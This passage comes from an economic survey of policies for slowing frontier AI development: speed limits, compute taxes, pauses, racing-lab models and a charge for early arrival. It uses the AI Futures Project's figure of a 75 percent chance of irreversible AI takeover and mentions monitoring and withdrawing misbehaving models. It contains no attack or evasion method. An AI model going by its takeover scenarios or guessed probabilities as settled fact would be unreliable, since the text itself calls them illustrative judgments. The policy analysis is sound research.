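The calculations so far treat the tax as a speed limit, which costs a pacing firm nothing. A real tax would charge pacing firms too, and might make them advance more slowly than g. Since there is no danger at speed g, going slower would delay the benefits of AI without making anyone safer. In this model, a government that cared mainly about safety would do best to set a limit of exactly g, which would keep firms that start on the threshold out of danger.

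*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a more general argument for limits. It models a single firm that may know more than the regulator about whether a technology is harmful. The firm learns by scaling the technology up and by waiting, and it gains more than society if the technology turns out well or loses less if it turns out badly. Of the many policies the regulator can choose, including taxes on the level of technology, an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows. This limit caps progress in each period and changes as new information arrives.

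The limit works because a firm under it can go slower but not faster. If the firm slows down, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and either is good for society. Taxing development below the limit could make the firm stop early even though the technology is safe. A regulator would then be tempted to remove the tax, and a firm that expected this might change its plans in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the result still holds if waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm, such as through AI safety research.

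This result covers the worst case, so a tax could still do better on average. It also involves no rival, so it doesn't show how to get firms to pace themselves instead of racing. The government must know g to set a limit of g, but to set the right tax it must also know how firms respond to prices.

### A fixed rate of safety progress

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. With a third, pacing would be harder to sustain, because any one firm that kept racing could put everyone above the threshold.

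The more important assumption is that g is constant and outside the firms' control. They can neither hire more safety researchers to raise the threshold nor neglect safety to gain speed. A firm that could raise the threshold would have another way to reduce the danger, but it might leave that work to its rival, since both would benefit.

The tax could also slow safety progress, since safety researchers need compute and new models to study. Suppose a tax on all compute slows capability and safety in the same proportion. With g = 0.3 at full speed, κA² = 1 and m = 0.6, g then falls to 0.18. The probability of disaster rises from 30 percent to 44 percent if danger ends on arrival, and from 69 percent to 86 percent if it lasts until safety catches up. The levels of danger are the same as before, but each lasts two thirds longer. A government that wanted the benefits described above would have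 to leave safety research untaxed.

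## The value of one month of delay in a calibrated model

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a system below the safety threshold is harmless. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan instead treats safety knowledge as a stock. Every addition makes all later systems somewhat less dangerous, but no amount makes them perfectly safe. This makes it possible to calculate how much danger a month of delay removes and adds, and when in the takeoff period waiting starts to do harm.

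### How knowledge lowers the hazard

At any moment, the hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The capability level F advances according to the law in the second section. As before, h(F) is the state hazard per month and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the speed dF/dt gives a monthly hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which Gan scales so that an increase of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the hazard at a given capability and speed.

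The formula assumes that what researchers learn from a weak model protects just as well against a strong one. That is doubtful, and Gan also works out what happens if the knowledge becomes less useful.

Safety knowledge grows by σ·y(s) a month, where s is the share of compute that a developer puts into safety research. y(s) equals 1 at the usual share, which Gan sets at 5 percent. At that share, half of the learning comes from studying models the developer has already released, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of s. A developer that put all its compute into safety research would therefore learn only 2.74 times as fast as usual.

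If the share stays at 5 percent and σ is constant, S is σ times the number of months elapsed. Safety progress is therefore calendar-driven, and it does not speed up when compute grows eightfold during the takeoff period. A tax on capability research that left the safety share alone would delay each capability level without changing S on any date, so developers would reach each level with more safety knowledge than they would without the tax.

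### Where the scenario's numbers come from

The benefit of delay depends on σ, which nobody has measured. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's worked example of what outside risk assessors might conclude. In the example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, the cap on assessed risk described earlier, the chance falls to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. These numbers are judgments rather than estimates from data. The group offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

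Gan derives σ from the 40 percent figure by treating the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues at its usual share and compute does not grow. A σ of 0.086 a month gives exactly 40 percent. A month of ordinary research then removes 1 − e^(−0.086), or 8.3 percent, of all later hazard. This percentage is the safety yield, and it only restates the assessors' judgment in different units. If they had put the risk under the regime at 60 percent, the same method would have given a yield of 3.6 percent.

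The method may overstate the value of delay. The AI Futures Project expects a safety-case regime to slow companies down and also to encourage them to use safer but more expensive kinds of AI, monitor their systems more closely, and withdraw any model they catch misbehaving. If these measures account for part of the fall to 40 percent, time alone yields less than 8.3 percent a month. On the other hand, the group wants most of the delay to come late in the takeoff period, and in Gan's model a later pause would need a higher yield to reach 40 percent.

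Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, although its 11 forecasters' estimates ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. These estimates are not directly comparable with 75 percent, because neither group was asked to assume an 18-month takeoff at full speed.

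The survey also included a question close to one about a uniform tax. Respondents chose which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 percent preferred slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Opinion may well have changed since 2023.

### What a month removes and what it adds

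Suppose a developer pauses capability research for a month and then resumes its original plan, reaching every later level a month late. Let A be the cumulative hazard remaining when the pause begins. Let w be the hazard of standing still, h(F)·e^(−S), which contains no step hazard because capability is not advancing. Let m be the knowledge the developer gains during the month, which is σ if it keeps its usual safety share.

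The month adds about w to the cumulative hazard. The new knowledge cuts all later hazard by a fraction of about m, which removes about mA. The value of a month is the difference:

v = mA − w

Delay lowers the probability of catastrophe when v is positive, which means when

m > w/A

A month of delay therefore lowers catastrophic risk only if safety knowledge grows faster than the danger of waiting that month divided by all the danger still to come. Binder's stopping rule uses the same kind of comparison, but with background dangers such as nuclear war in place of the danger from AI systems already in use.

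The table applies the condition to Gan's full-speed path. Gan gives the starting value and the month it reaches zero, and the other figures follow from the paper's formulas.

| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Required growth of knowledge (w/A) | Value of a month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.4% | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 1.4% | 0.088 |
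| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 4.9% | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.088 | 9.6% | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | 28% | −0.126 |

The fitted yield corresponds to a growth rate of 8.6 percent a month. At the start, the required rate is about a fiftieth of that, but it reaches the fitted rate near month 15.9. After that, a pause adds risk, because the developer already has a dangerous system in use and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to remove.

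The finding that delay lowers risk is more robust than the estimate of how much, at least early on. If the yield were a quarter of the fitted value and full-speed risk were still 75 percent, a month of delay would lower risk at any point until just after month 13. But a month of delay at the start would remove only 0.027 of cumulative hazard instead of 0.117.

The sign also does not depend on how dangerous AI is overall, because halving h and k halves both mA and w. Two people who put the risk at 5 percent and 75 percent should agree about which months of delay are worth having if they agree on the yield and on how the danger is spread across capability levels.

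The value of delay depends on how the developer uses its research compute during the pause. If it moves that compute into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. A month of delay at the start is then worth 0.255, and further delay remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, it learns half as fast as usual, and further delay stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

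All these dates depend on the assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. In one variant, Gan lets the final system's state hazard continue after arrival and shrink only as safety knowledge grows. At arrival, the hazard still ahead is w/σ, so the required growth rate equals σ, and it is lower at every earlier date. A month of delay therefore lowers risk right up to arrival. Delay helps because people are exposed to the final system until research makes it safe, and it lets more of that research happen while they are still using a weaker one. The threshold example in the previous section gave the same result.

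### Twelve months at the start

During a longer pause, knowledge keeps accumulating, so waiting becomes less dangerous as it goes on. Gan shows that a pause of δ months changes cumulative hazard by

−v·(1 − e^(−mδ))/m

The fraction is the length of the pause in effective months, which is the number of months at the initial hazard that would add the same danger. A long pause therefore helps whenever a short one at the same date would.

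If a developer pauses for 12 months at the start, with the usual safety share, the hazard of standing still begins at 0.00235 a month. The 12 months count as 7.48 effective months, so the pause adds 0.018 to the total hazard. The developer also gains 12 × 0.086, or 1.03, units of knowledge during the pause, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.356. This reduces later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Adding the 0.018 from the pause gives a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

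Gan chose σ to make the answer 40 percent, so that figure is less informative than the balance between the two effects. The year removes about 50 times as much hazard as it adds, mainly because the first system is much less dangerous than the last. Even with the knowledge that a developer gains at full speed, the total hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of the takeoff period to 1.20 a month at the end.

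The calculation also depends on compute not growing during the pause. If compute keeps growing, a developer that resumes with its usual share of compute devoted to research finishes only 5.2 months late, so it reaches the most dangerous levels with about five months of extra safety knowledge instead of twelve. On Gan's equations, this raises the probability of catastrophe from 40 to 52 percent. To keep the full benefit, a government would have to limit research compute after the pause to what the developer would have used at the same stage without a pause. After a one-year pause, that limit would be an eighth of the developer's compute, instead of the usual half.

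### From a pause to a tax

A constant tax, like a permanent cut in the share of compute that goes to capability research, spreads its delay over the whole takeoff period. In the companion paper on racing laboratories, Gan calculates the value of a month for such a cut. For a small cut from full speed, each month added to the takeoff period removes 0.083 of cumulative hazard. (The match with the 8.3 percent yield is a coincidence.)

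This is less than the 0.117 from a month's pause at the start. The delay from a permanent cut builds up gradually, so it gives the early levels little extra protection, and part of it falls late in the takeoff period, when dangerous systems are in use.

The next table applies the equations to larger cuts and to three levels of full-speed risk. For the taxes, it assumes unit-elastic demand, a constant rate, and a safety share that stays at 5 percent. The 40 percent in the last row is the judgment that Gan used to fit the yield. The other results for slower paths are calculated from the model.

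| Path | Takeoff period ends (month) | Risk if 75% at full speed | If 25% | If 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| 100% tax | 22.1 | 66% | 20% | 3.9% |
| 12-month pause at the start, compute growing | 23.2 | 52% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 550% tax | 30 | 47% | 12% | 2.3% |
| 12-month pause at the start, compute frozen | 30 | 40% | 10% | 1.9% |

With no growth in safety knowledge, the 100 percent tax raises the probability of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points and the 550 percent tax raises it by 5.4. With the fitted yield, they lower it by 9 and 28 points. The break-even yield is about 1.8 percent a month for the smaller tax and 1.5 percent for the larger, both roughly a fifth of the fitted yield. These are much higher than the 0.2 percent needed to justify a short pause at the start, because a permanent tax also prolongs the most dangerous months.

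These results depend on the tax not slowing safety research. Suppose the 100 percent tax also halves the compute that developers use for safety. Learning slows by only 15 percent, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. But slower learning reduces protection throughout the takeoff period, including the months that would have happened without the tax. Gan's equations then give a 74.6 percent probability of catastrophe, so almost all of the tax's benefit disappears.

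### Early delay and late delay

In the scenario so far, a month of delay is worth less the later it comes in the takeoff period, so a government that can impose only a limited amount of delay should use it early. The AI Futures Project, whose numbers the scenario uses, would rather save it for late in the takeoff period. The disagreement is about whether safety research becomes more productive as AI advances and how well early lessons carry over to later systems.

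To test this, Gan lets the yield rise with capability and lets knowledge fade as capability advances. Knowledge then changes at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F)·y(s) − d·(dF/dt)·S

If d equals ln 2, half of what researchers knew at the start of the takeoff period is still useful at the end. The loss depends on how far capability advances, not on how much time passes, so knowledge does not fade during a pause. An example might be a test that works on one generation of models and fails on the next.

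In each of the four cases below, a developer pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety. It then follows the path it would otherwise have taken, a year late. The probability of catastrophe without the pause is 75 percent in all four cases.

| Yield during the takeoff period | Knowledge kept to the end | Best month to start | Fall in probability if the pause starts at once | Fall at the best start |
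|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A tripling yield alone does not justify delaying the pause. Capability grows slowly at first, so after 12 months at full speed the yield is only about 38 percent higher than at the start. Also, when knowledge lasts, an immediate pause removes almost nine tenths of all later hazard, and a later, more productive pause could remove only part of the rest.

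Fading alone moves the best start by about two months, but the gain from waiting is only 0.03 points. Waiting helps more when the yield also rises. When knowledge fades, an early pause leaves the last and most dangerous systems poorly protected, so extra knowledge late in the takeoff period removes more hazard. A rising yield provides that extra knowledge. With both effects, the best pause starts in month 9.2 and leaves a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

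Even this "late" pause begins before the developer has covered a fifth of the capability index. If it started later, the developer would take too many steps without protection and then pause with a more dangerous system. Timing matters somewhat more when the takeoff period is longer. If takeoff lasts 36 months, the yield triples, and half of knowledge fades, then the best start is month 26.1, which gains 6.2 points over pausing at once.

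Late delay can be worthwhile for other reasons too, as with the rule, described earlier, that makes developers do their research with older models. When Gan sets the lag to cause a year of delay, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6.8 points in the basic scenario, by 36.0 points if safety research becomes more productive as compute grows, and by 29.8 points if the final system's state hazard continues after the takeoff period. But if the yield is a quarter of the fitted value, the same kind of rule raises the probability by 12.1 points, so saving delay for the end is riskier than using it early.

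A constant tax causes most of its delay early, which looks bad in Bostrom's model and better in Gan's because the two assume very different rates of learning. In the Bostrom scenario described earlier, safety progress becomes more than 20 times as fast once AGI exists, whereas in Gan's most favourable case for waiting, it triples and knowledge fades. Someone who expects a burst of progress as large as Bostrom's should prefer a rising tax or a later pause.

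### What a regulator can promise

A government that slows AI may want to promise both that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no capability level will arrive more than a set number of months late. The second promise matters if a foreign rival is close behind. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and the maximum delay at 12 months. Whether any rule can satisfy both limits depends on how productive safety research is.

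Without safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To lower the hazard to the ceiling, safety knowledge, S, must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. Even with all compute in safety research, S grows by at most 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If research produced less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted amount of knowledge, 30 months would not be enough, and no pause, tax or cap could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

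This limit is optimistic about what the government can achieve, because a developer that put all its compute into safety research would never build the final system. Gan finds a rule that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Under this rule, the developer spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats the full-speed path with a small share of its compute and puts the rest into safety. This is the costly plan from the first section that left an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan leaves open whether any rule would work between 0.57 and 0.69. If half of early knowledge fades, the plan needs productivity slightly above the fitted value.

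Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The limits stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because the ceiling falls with the assumed risk, to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018 a month. If a government kept the original ceiling in a less dangerous world, its promise would be much easier to keep. With a 36-month takeoff period, the limits are 0.50 and 0.59.

A tax alone falls far short of these promises, even at the fitted productivity. If safety research stays at 5 percent of compute, S grows by 0.086 a month and takes 47 months to reach 4.05. With the demand assumed earlier, extending the takeoff period that long would require a tax of nearly 6,000 percent, and development would finish 29 months late. The 550 percent tax uses the whole year the deadline allows, but the hazard just before arrival is still about 0.38 a month, nearly eight times the ceiling.

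However, a ceiling on monthly hazard can still allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. In Gan's simulations, the developer keeps to the ceiling by slowing down and moving the freed compute into safety research. If the productivity of safety research is only a quarter of the fitted value, keeping to the ceiling takes 52 months of delay and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 95 percent, because the hazard is lower but lasts much longer.

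A tax has the opposite weakness, in that it leaves the risk uncertain. Once developers have responded to the tax, the arrival date does not depend on how productive safety research turns out to be, but the risk does. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the fitted value, a 550 percent tax still delays the end of the takeoff period by 12 months, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 72 percent.

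## How competing labs respond when safety improves on its own

The previous section assumed that developers follow whatever path a tax or pause sets. But competing labs choose their own speed, and they may go faster when safety research improves. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three labs in the same takeoff period and calculates how fast each would go. The paper's equations can also be used to calculate a charge that would remove the labs' reasons to race, although the paper does not study a tax itself.

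### What a lab gains from a head start

Each of the three labs has its own AI system and compute, and chooses a constant share of that compute for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge grows with elapsed time, as before, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

If there is no catastrophe, every lab is worth an amount B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, representing commercial leadership. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by e^κ. With Gan's κ of 0.075, a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three arrive together. Arriving first therefore improves a lab's chance of leading but doesn't guarantee it, perhaps because customers can switch to a later model.

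Each lab chooses its research share to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (pΠ + B)

Here H is the cumulative hazard of the whole industry, T is the month the lab arrives, p is its probability of winning the prize, and r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. Only differences between arrival dates affect p, so a tax that delayed every lab by the same number of months would not change any lab's chance of winning.

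### The hurdle for one more month

Suppose N labs are tied and one considers delaying its system by a month. If all N labs waited, the industry's cumulative hazard would fall by V, the value of a month's delay. But this lab runs just one of the N systems, so its delay alone reduces the hazard by only V/N.

The delay reduces the value of the lab's stake by r through discounting, and it also lowers the lab's chance of winning. With three level labs and κ at 0.075, that chance falls by about 1.7 percentage points. The expected prize, pΠ, is half of the lab's final stake, pΠ + B, so the lower chance reduces that stake by 2.5 percent. In general, this reduction is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). Gan sets π at 0.5.

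The lab is willing to wait when V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle, which is the value that a month must have before a racing lab will accept it:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so the delay removes the full V without changing any lab's chance of winning. The only downside is discounting, so the delay breaks even when V = r.

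| Part of a racing lab's hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the danger to other labs | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| The contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3 |

A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the labs would if they decided together. But nobody has measured the 7.5 percent. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, calculates that a month is worth 8.3 percent at that speed, and sets κ to make up the difference. The calculation shows that discounting and disregard for other labs' losses, which total 0.75 percent, cannot explain such a fast race in this scenario, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is this intense.

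### Racing and the common rule

The next table gives the outcomes when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent.

| Who sets the speed | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
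| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A lab that spends only 0.06 percent of its compute on research can still do a substantial amount of it, because compute doubles every six months. By month 69, compute has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than three times what a racing lab used for research at the start.

The 12-month limit matters because the model leaves out rivals that the rule doesn't bind. If China could catch up in about a year, as the AI Futures Project estimates, American labs could not spend 69 months on the takeoff period without losing their lead. The 30-month path is the one the 550 percent tax produced in the previous section.

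The common rule maximises the labs' joint value, so it is best only for the labs. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which would justify going faster, and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe, which would justify going slower.

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the unlimited common rule. But if labs first counted all the danger from their own research, they would cut their research share to 3.1 percent and the risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that would close only 39 percent of the original gap. The two incentives reinforce each other, because even a modest prize will make a lab hurry if it ignores two thirds of the danger it creates.

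The risk is also higher when more labs compete. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its compute into research and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, each puts in the maximum of 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent. These figures assume that the industry's hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs.

One lab slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a rule for all three. If it cuts research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, because the contest is then effectively between two labs. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. If the prize were smaller, the other labs could instead speed up at first.

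Gan finds that labs could reach the common rule's pace without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. All three labs would then in effect share one system, so none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of the research it added. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would have access to the findings they did publish.

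### Spending safety gains on speed

Suppose the safety yield is 25 percent higher than Gan's fitted value. If the labs kept their speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent.

The table shows the same response at other yields. The arrival dates for the middle rows come from the formula in the second section.

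| Safety yield relative to the fitted value | Risk at 50% research | Share that racing labs choose | Takeoff period (months) | Risk with racing labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 14.6 | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 16.9 | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 15.6 | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 14.6 | 44% |

At the higher yields, the labs offset between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk by speeding up. Better safety research still lowers risk in every row, but a forecast that assumes labs will keep their present speed overstates the benefit. A limit that held research at 50 percent would preserve the full reduction.

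Labs also speed up when the yield of safety research is lower, because the value of waiting another month first rises and then falls as the yield increases. At a yield of zero, the value is negative because waiting only adds exposure. At a somewhat higher yield, each month removes more of the danger ahead. At a very high yield, so little danger lies ahead that another month removes little.

A simplified example shows why the value of a month's delay peaks at a moderate rate of knowledge growth, σ per month. If waiting carries no danger and all the remaining danger lies t months away, safety knowledge will have multiplied that danger by e^(−σt) by the time it arrives. A month's delay removes a further fraction of about σ, so its value is proportional to σe^(−σt), which peaks at σ = 1/t. If the danger is 16 months away, the peak is at 0.063, not far below the fitted 0.086. Including the danger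 of waiting moves the peak to a higher σ, and in Gan's full calculation the fitted σ is close to the peak at racing speed.

The value of a month can fall below 8.3 percent when safety research gets either better or much worse. If its yield rises, labs speed up, arriving with less knowledge and more danger, until a month is worth 8.3 percent again. If its yield is only three quarters of the fitted value, a month is worth less than 8.3 percent at any speed, so labs go as fast as they can.

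The common rule also allows more speed when the yield rises. On its slow path, most of the danger is years away and the peak is at a much lower yield. A 10 percent rise in the yield therefore lowers the value of a month by 33 percent, compared with 2 percent at racing speed. With a 25 percent higher yield, research under the rule rises from 0.06 to 0.22 percent. The risk still falls, from 5.8 to 4.9 percent, because the rule accounts for all of the danger.

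All these results assume that a fixed share of compute goes to safety. If a lab could choose that share, it would move compute from serving customers to safety, since customers bring it no revenue in this game. Real labs depend on customer revenue, so it is hard to say how much safety research they would choose to do.

### A charge for arriving early

The calculations in this part use Gan's equations but do not appear in the paper. Labs can try to undo any uniform slowdown. Suppose a government halved every lab's compute. The labs would have the same reasons to hurry, so they would want to do the same amount of research. They would raise the share of compute they use for research from 50 percent to the maximum of 95 percent and arrive in month 18.3, only about nine days later than without the cut. If they kept the share unchanged, they would arrive in month 22.1. The example exaggerates the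 response, because real labs would lose revenue by abandoning their customers, but it shows that the policy has to change what a lab gains from speed.

One way to do that is to charge a lab for each month by which it arrives early. Let c be the charge for one month, as a fraction of the lab's final stake. A month saved is then worth r + κ(N − 1)π/N − c to the lab, and it still adds V/N to the hazard. Setting the two equal gives a new hurdle:

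V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π − Nc

To make this equal to the common rule's hurdle, r, the charge must be

c = [(N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π]/N

With three labs, the tax is (0.5 + 7.5)/3, or about 2.7 percent of a lab's final stake for each month of earlier arrival. A lab with a $1 trillion stake would owe about $27 billion for each of those months.

The charge has to stop at month 69, when labs following the common rule arrive. Otherwise a lab far behind could keep saving 2.7 percent a month by waiting, while losing only 0.25 percent to discounting, and it would never finish. With that end date, all three labs arrive in month 69 and none of them pays. A lab that departed from the rule and arrived in month 18 would owe the charge for 51 months, or about three quarters of its stake if the charge compounds.

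A smaller charge of 1.25 percent a month, ending around month 29, would still help. The hurdle falls to 4.5 percent, the labs arrive around when the charge ends, and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. A tax on research compute could produce the same delay, but each lab would pay about 1 percent of its final stake for every percentage point of compute it used for research, or about 9 percent in total at the 8.4 percent share the labs would choose. The labs would probably resist that more than a charge they could avoid.

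To set the charge, a regulator would need to know the number of serious contenders, their discount rate, and the product κπ, which measures how much a month's lead is worth in the contest. Investors' valuations might give some evidence about the last of these. A regulator could also infer it from the labs' behaviour, using Gan's formula

κπ = [V(x_R) − Nr]/(N − 1)

where x_R is the research share of a racing lab. Substituting this into the charge gives c = [V(x_R) − r]/N. But V depends on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety knowledge grows, and nobody has measured either. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the value of a month at racing speed would be 1.7 percent, and the charge would be only about 0.5 percent.

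The end date also depends on V and matters more than the rate. Labs still arrive on the end date if the charge is too high, because waiting longer saves them nothing, but a wrong end date makes them arrive at the wrong time. The regulator must also be able to tell when a lab has reached the end of the takeoff period, which a company facing a charge this large would have a strong reason to deny.

A related proposal makes developers liable for the harm they cause. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who decide when to deploy advanced AI. Each player loses D in a catastrophe, whoever deploys first, so D cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. A worse catastrophe therefore does not slow the race. In Gan's model, danger still restrains a lab somewhat, because a lab that slows down removes a third of V.

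Tan finds that private liability of 2D, the damage to both players, would end deployment that is expected to do more harm than good. Tan argues that this liability would deter unsafe deployment even though nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe, because developers cannot know in advance whether a failure would be existential or smaller. Sharing enough of the prize with the loser would also work. Reducing the prize also helps in Gan's model, where halving its share of industry value, with κ unchanged, lowers the hurdle to 4.5 percent, as the 1.25 percent charge does.

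### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the leading American AI labs (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which addresses safety but does not limit the speed of development. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results.

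The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called it a start. The accord's text leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

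Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from a head start. Making the four steps compulsory would not change this. The audits could still reduce risk by prompting labs to do more safety research. If they raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute at every lab, which is a generous assumption, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent.

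A drop of 21 points would still be a large achievement for a voluntary agreement. The model also does not account for how auditors could help pacing by revealing each lab's progress to the others. But the accord does not require auditors to publish their findings, so this benefit would depend on the companies agreeing to share them.

Gan also expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail, since each lab would gain by breaking it. That conclusion depends partly on the assumption that labs choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff period. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs sustain pacing by threatening to speed up if a rival does, but labs in Gan's model cannot respond that way. A pledge with good monitoring might therefore last longer than Gan's model implies. A legally binding common rule would avoid the problem but raise questions of competition law, because rival companies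 would be limiting their research together.

### Low risks and short takeoffs

The case for a strict common rule weakens if AI is less dangerous than the scenario assumes. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the rule sets the research share at 0.72 percent, and the risk falls to 3.8 percent. If that probability is instead 5 percent, one of the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers, Gan's equations give a research share of about 24 percent. This lowers the risk to about 3.9 percent and delays arrival by a little over four months, roughly the same delay as a 100 percent tax causes under the assumptions of the second section.

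At such low risks, labs in the model would also race without a contest between them. When the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, a month of delay at racing speed is worth less than 0.75 percent, so discounting and disregard for other labs' losses are enough to push research above half of compute. The formula for the corrective charge still holds, but a regulator could no longer use Gan's method to infer κπ from an assumed research share of 50 percent.

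A takeoff period shorter than about 13 months causes a different problem, because packing the same total danger into fewer months makes waiting more dangerous. At racing speed, another month of exposure adds 6.4 percent to the danger in a nine-month takeoff period and 2.6 percent in the 18-month one, while the benefit from extra knowledge is about 11 percent in both. The value of a month then peaks at a research share of 16 percent and falls at higher shares. No value of κ makes a 50 percent share a stable choice, because a lab whose rivals chose it would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible.

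This is a serious gap, because the median forecasts Gan cites for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075 instead, the model has a solution, in which labs race faster. They put 95 percent of their compute into research, which shortens the takeoff period from nine months to seven, and the probability of catastrophe is 77 percent.

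## Delay compared with paying for safety research directly

A tax on research compute raises money as well as slowing development, and a government could spend that money on making AI safer. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give this as one of three reasons to tax the industry, along with discouraging harm and sharing AI's gains more widely. They mostly mean spending on oversight, since it needs technical experts whom governments struggle to hire. The revenue could also pay for safety research, and we can compare the effect of that research with the effect of the delay using the equations in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

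Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. If half of that went to capability research, as in Gan's calibration, and demand were unit-elastic, a 100 percent tax on that research would raise about $2.5 billion a quarter from Anthropic alone. That is five times what the company would spend on safety compute at the calibration's 5 percent share.

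### Spending the revenue

In the calibrated scenario, a 100 percent tax lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent if safety research keeps its 5 percent of compute. The tax cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of compute, and the revenue is just enough to rent the idle 25 percent at its untaxed price. If the government rents it for safety researchers, their share rises from 5 to 30 percent.

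The table separates the two effects. Its figures follow from Gan's equations but are not in the paper. In the column without delay, the same amount of safety compute comes from customers instead.

| Tax | Delay | Safety share once the revenue is spent | Risk with delay alone | Risk with extra safety compute alone | Risk with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
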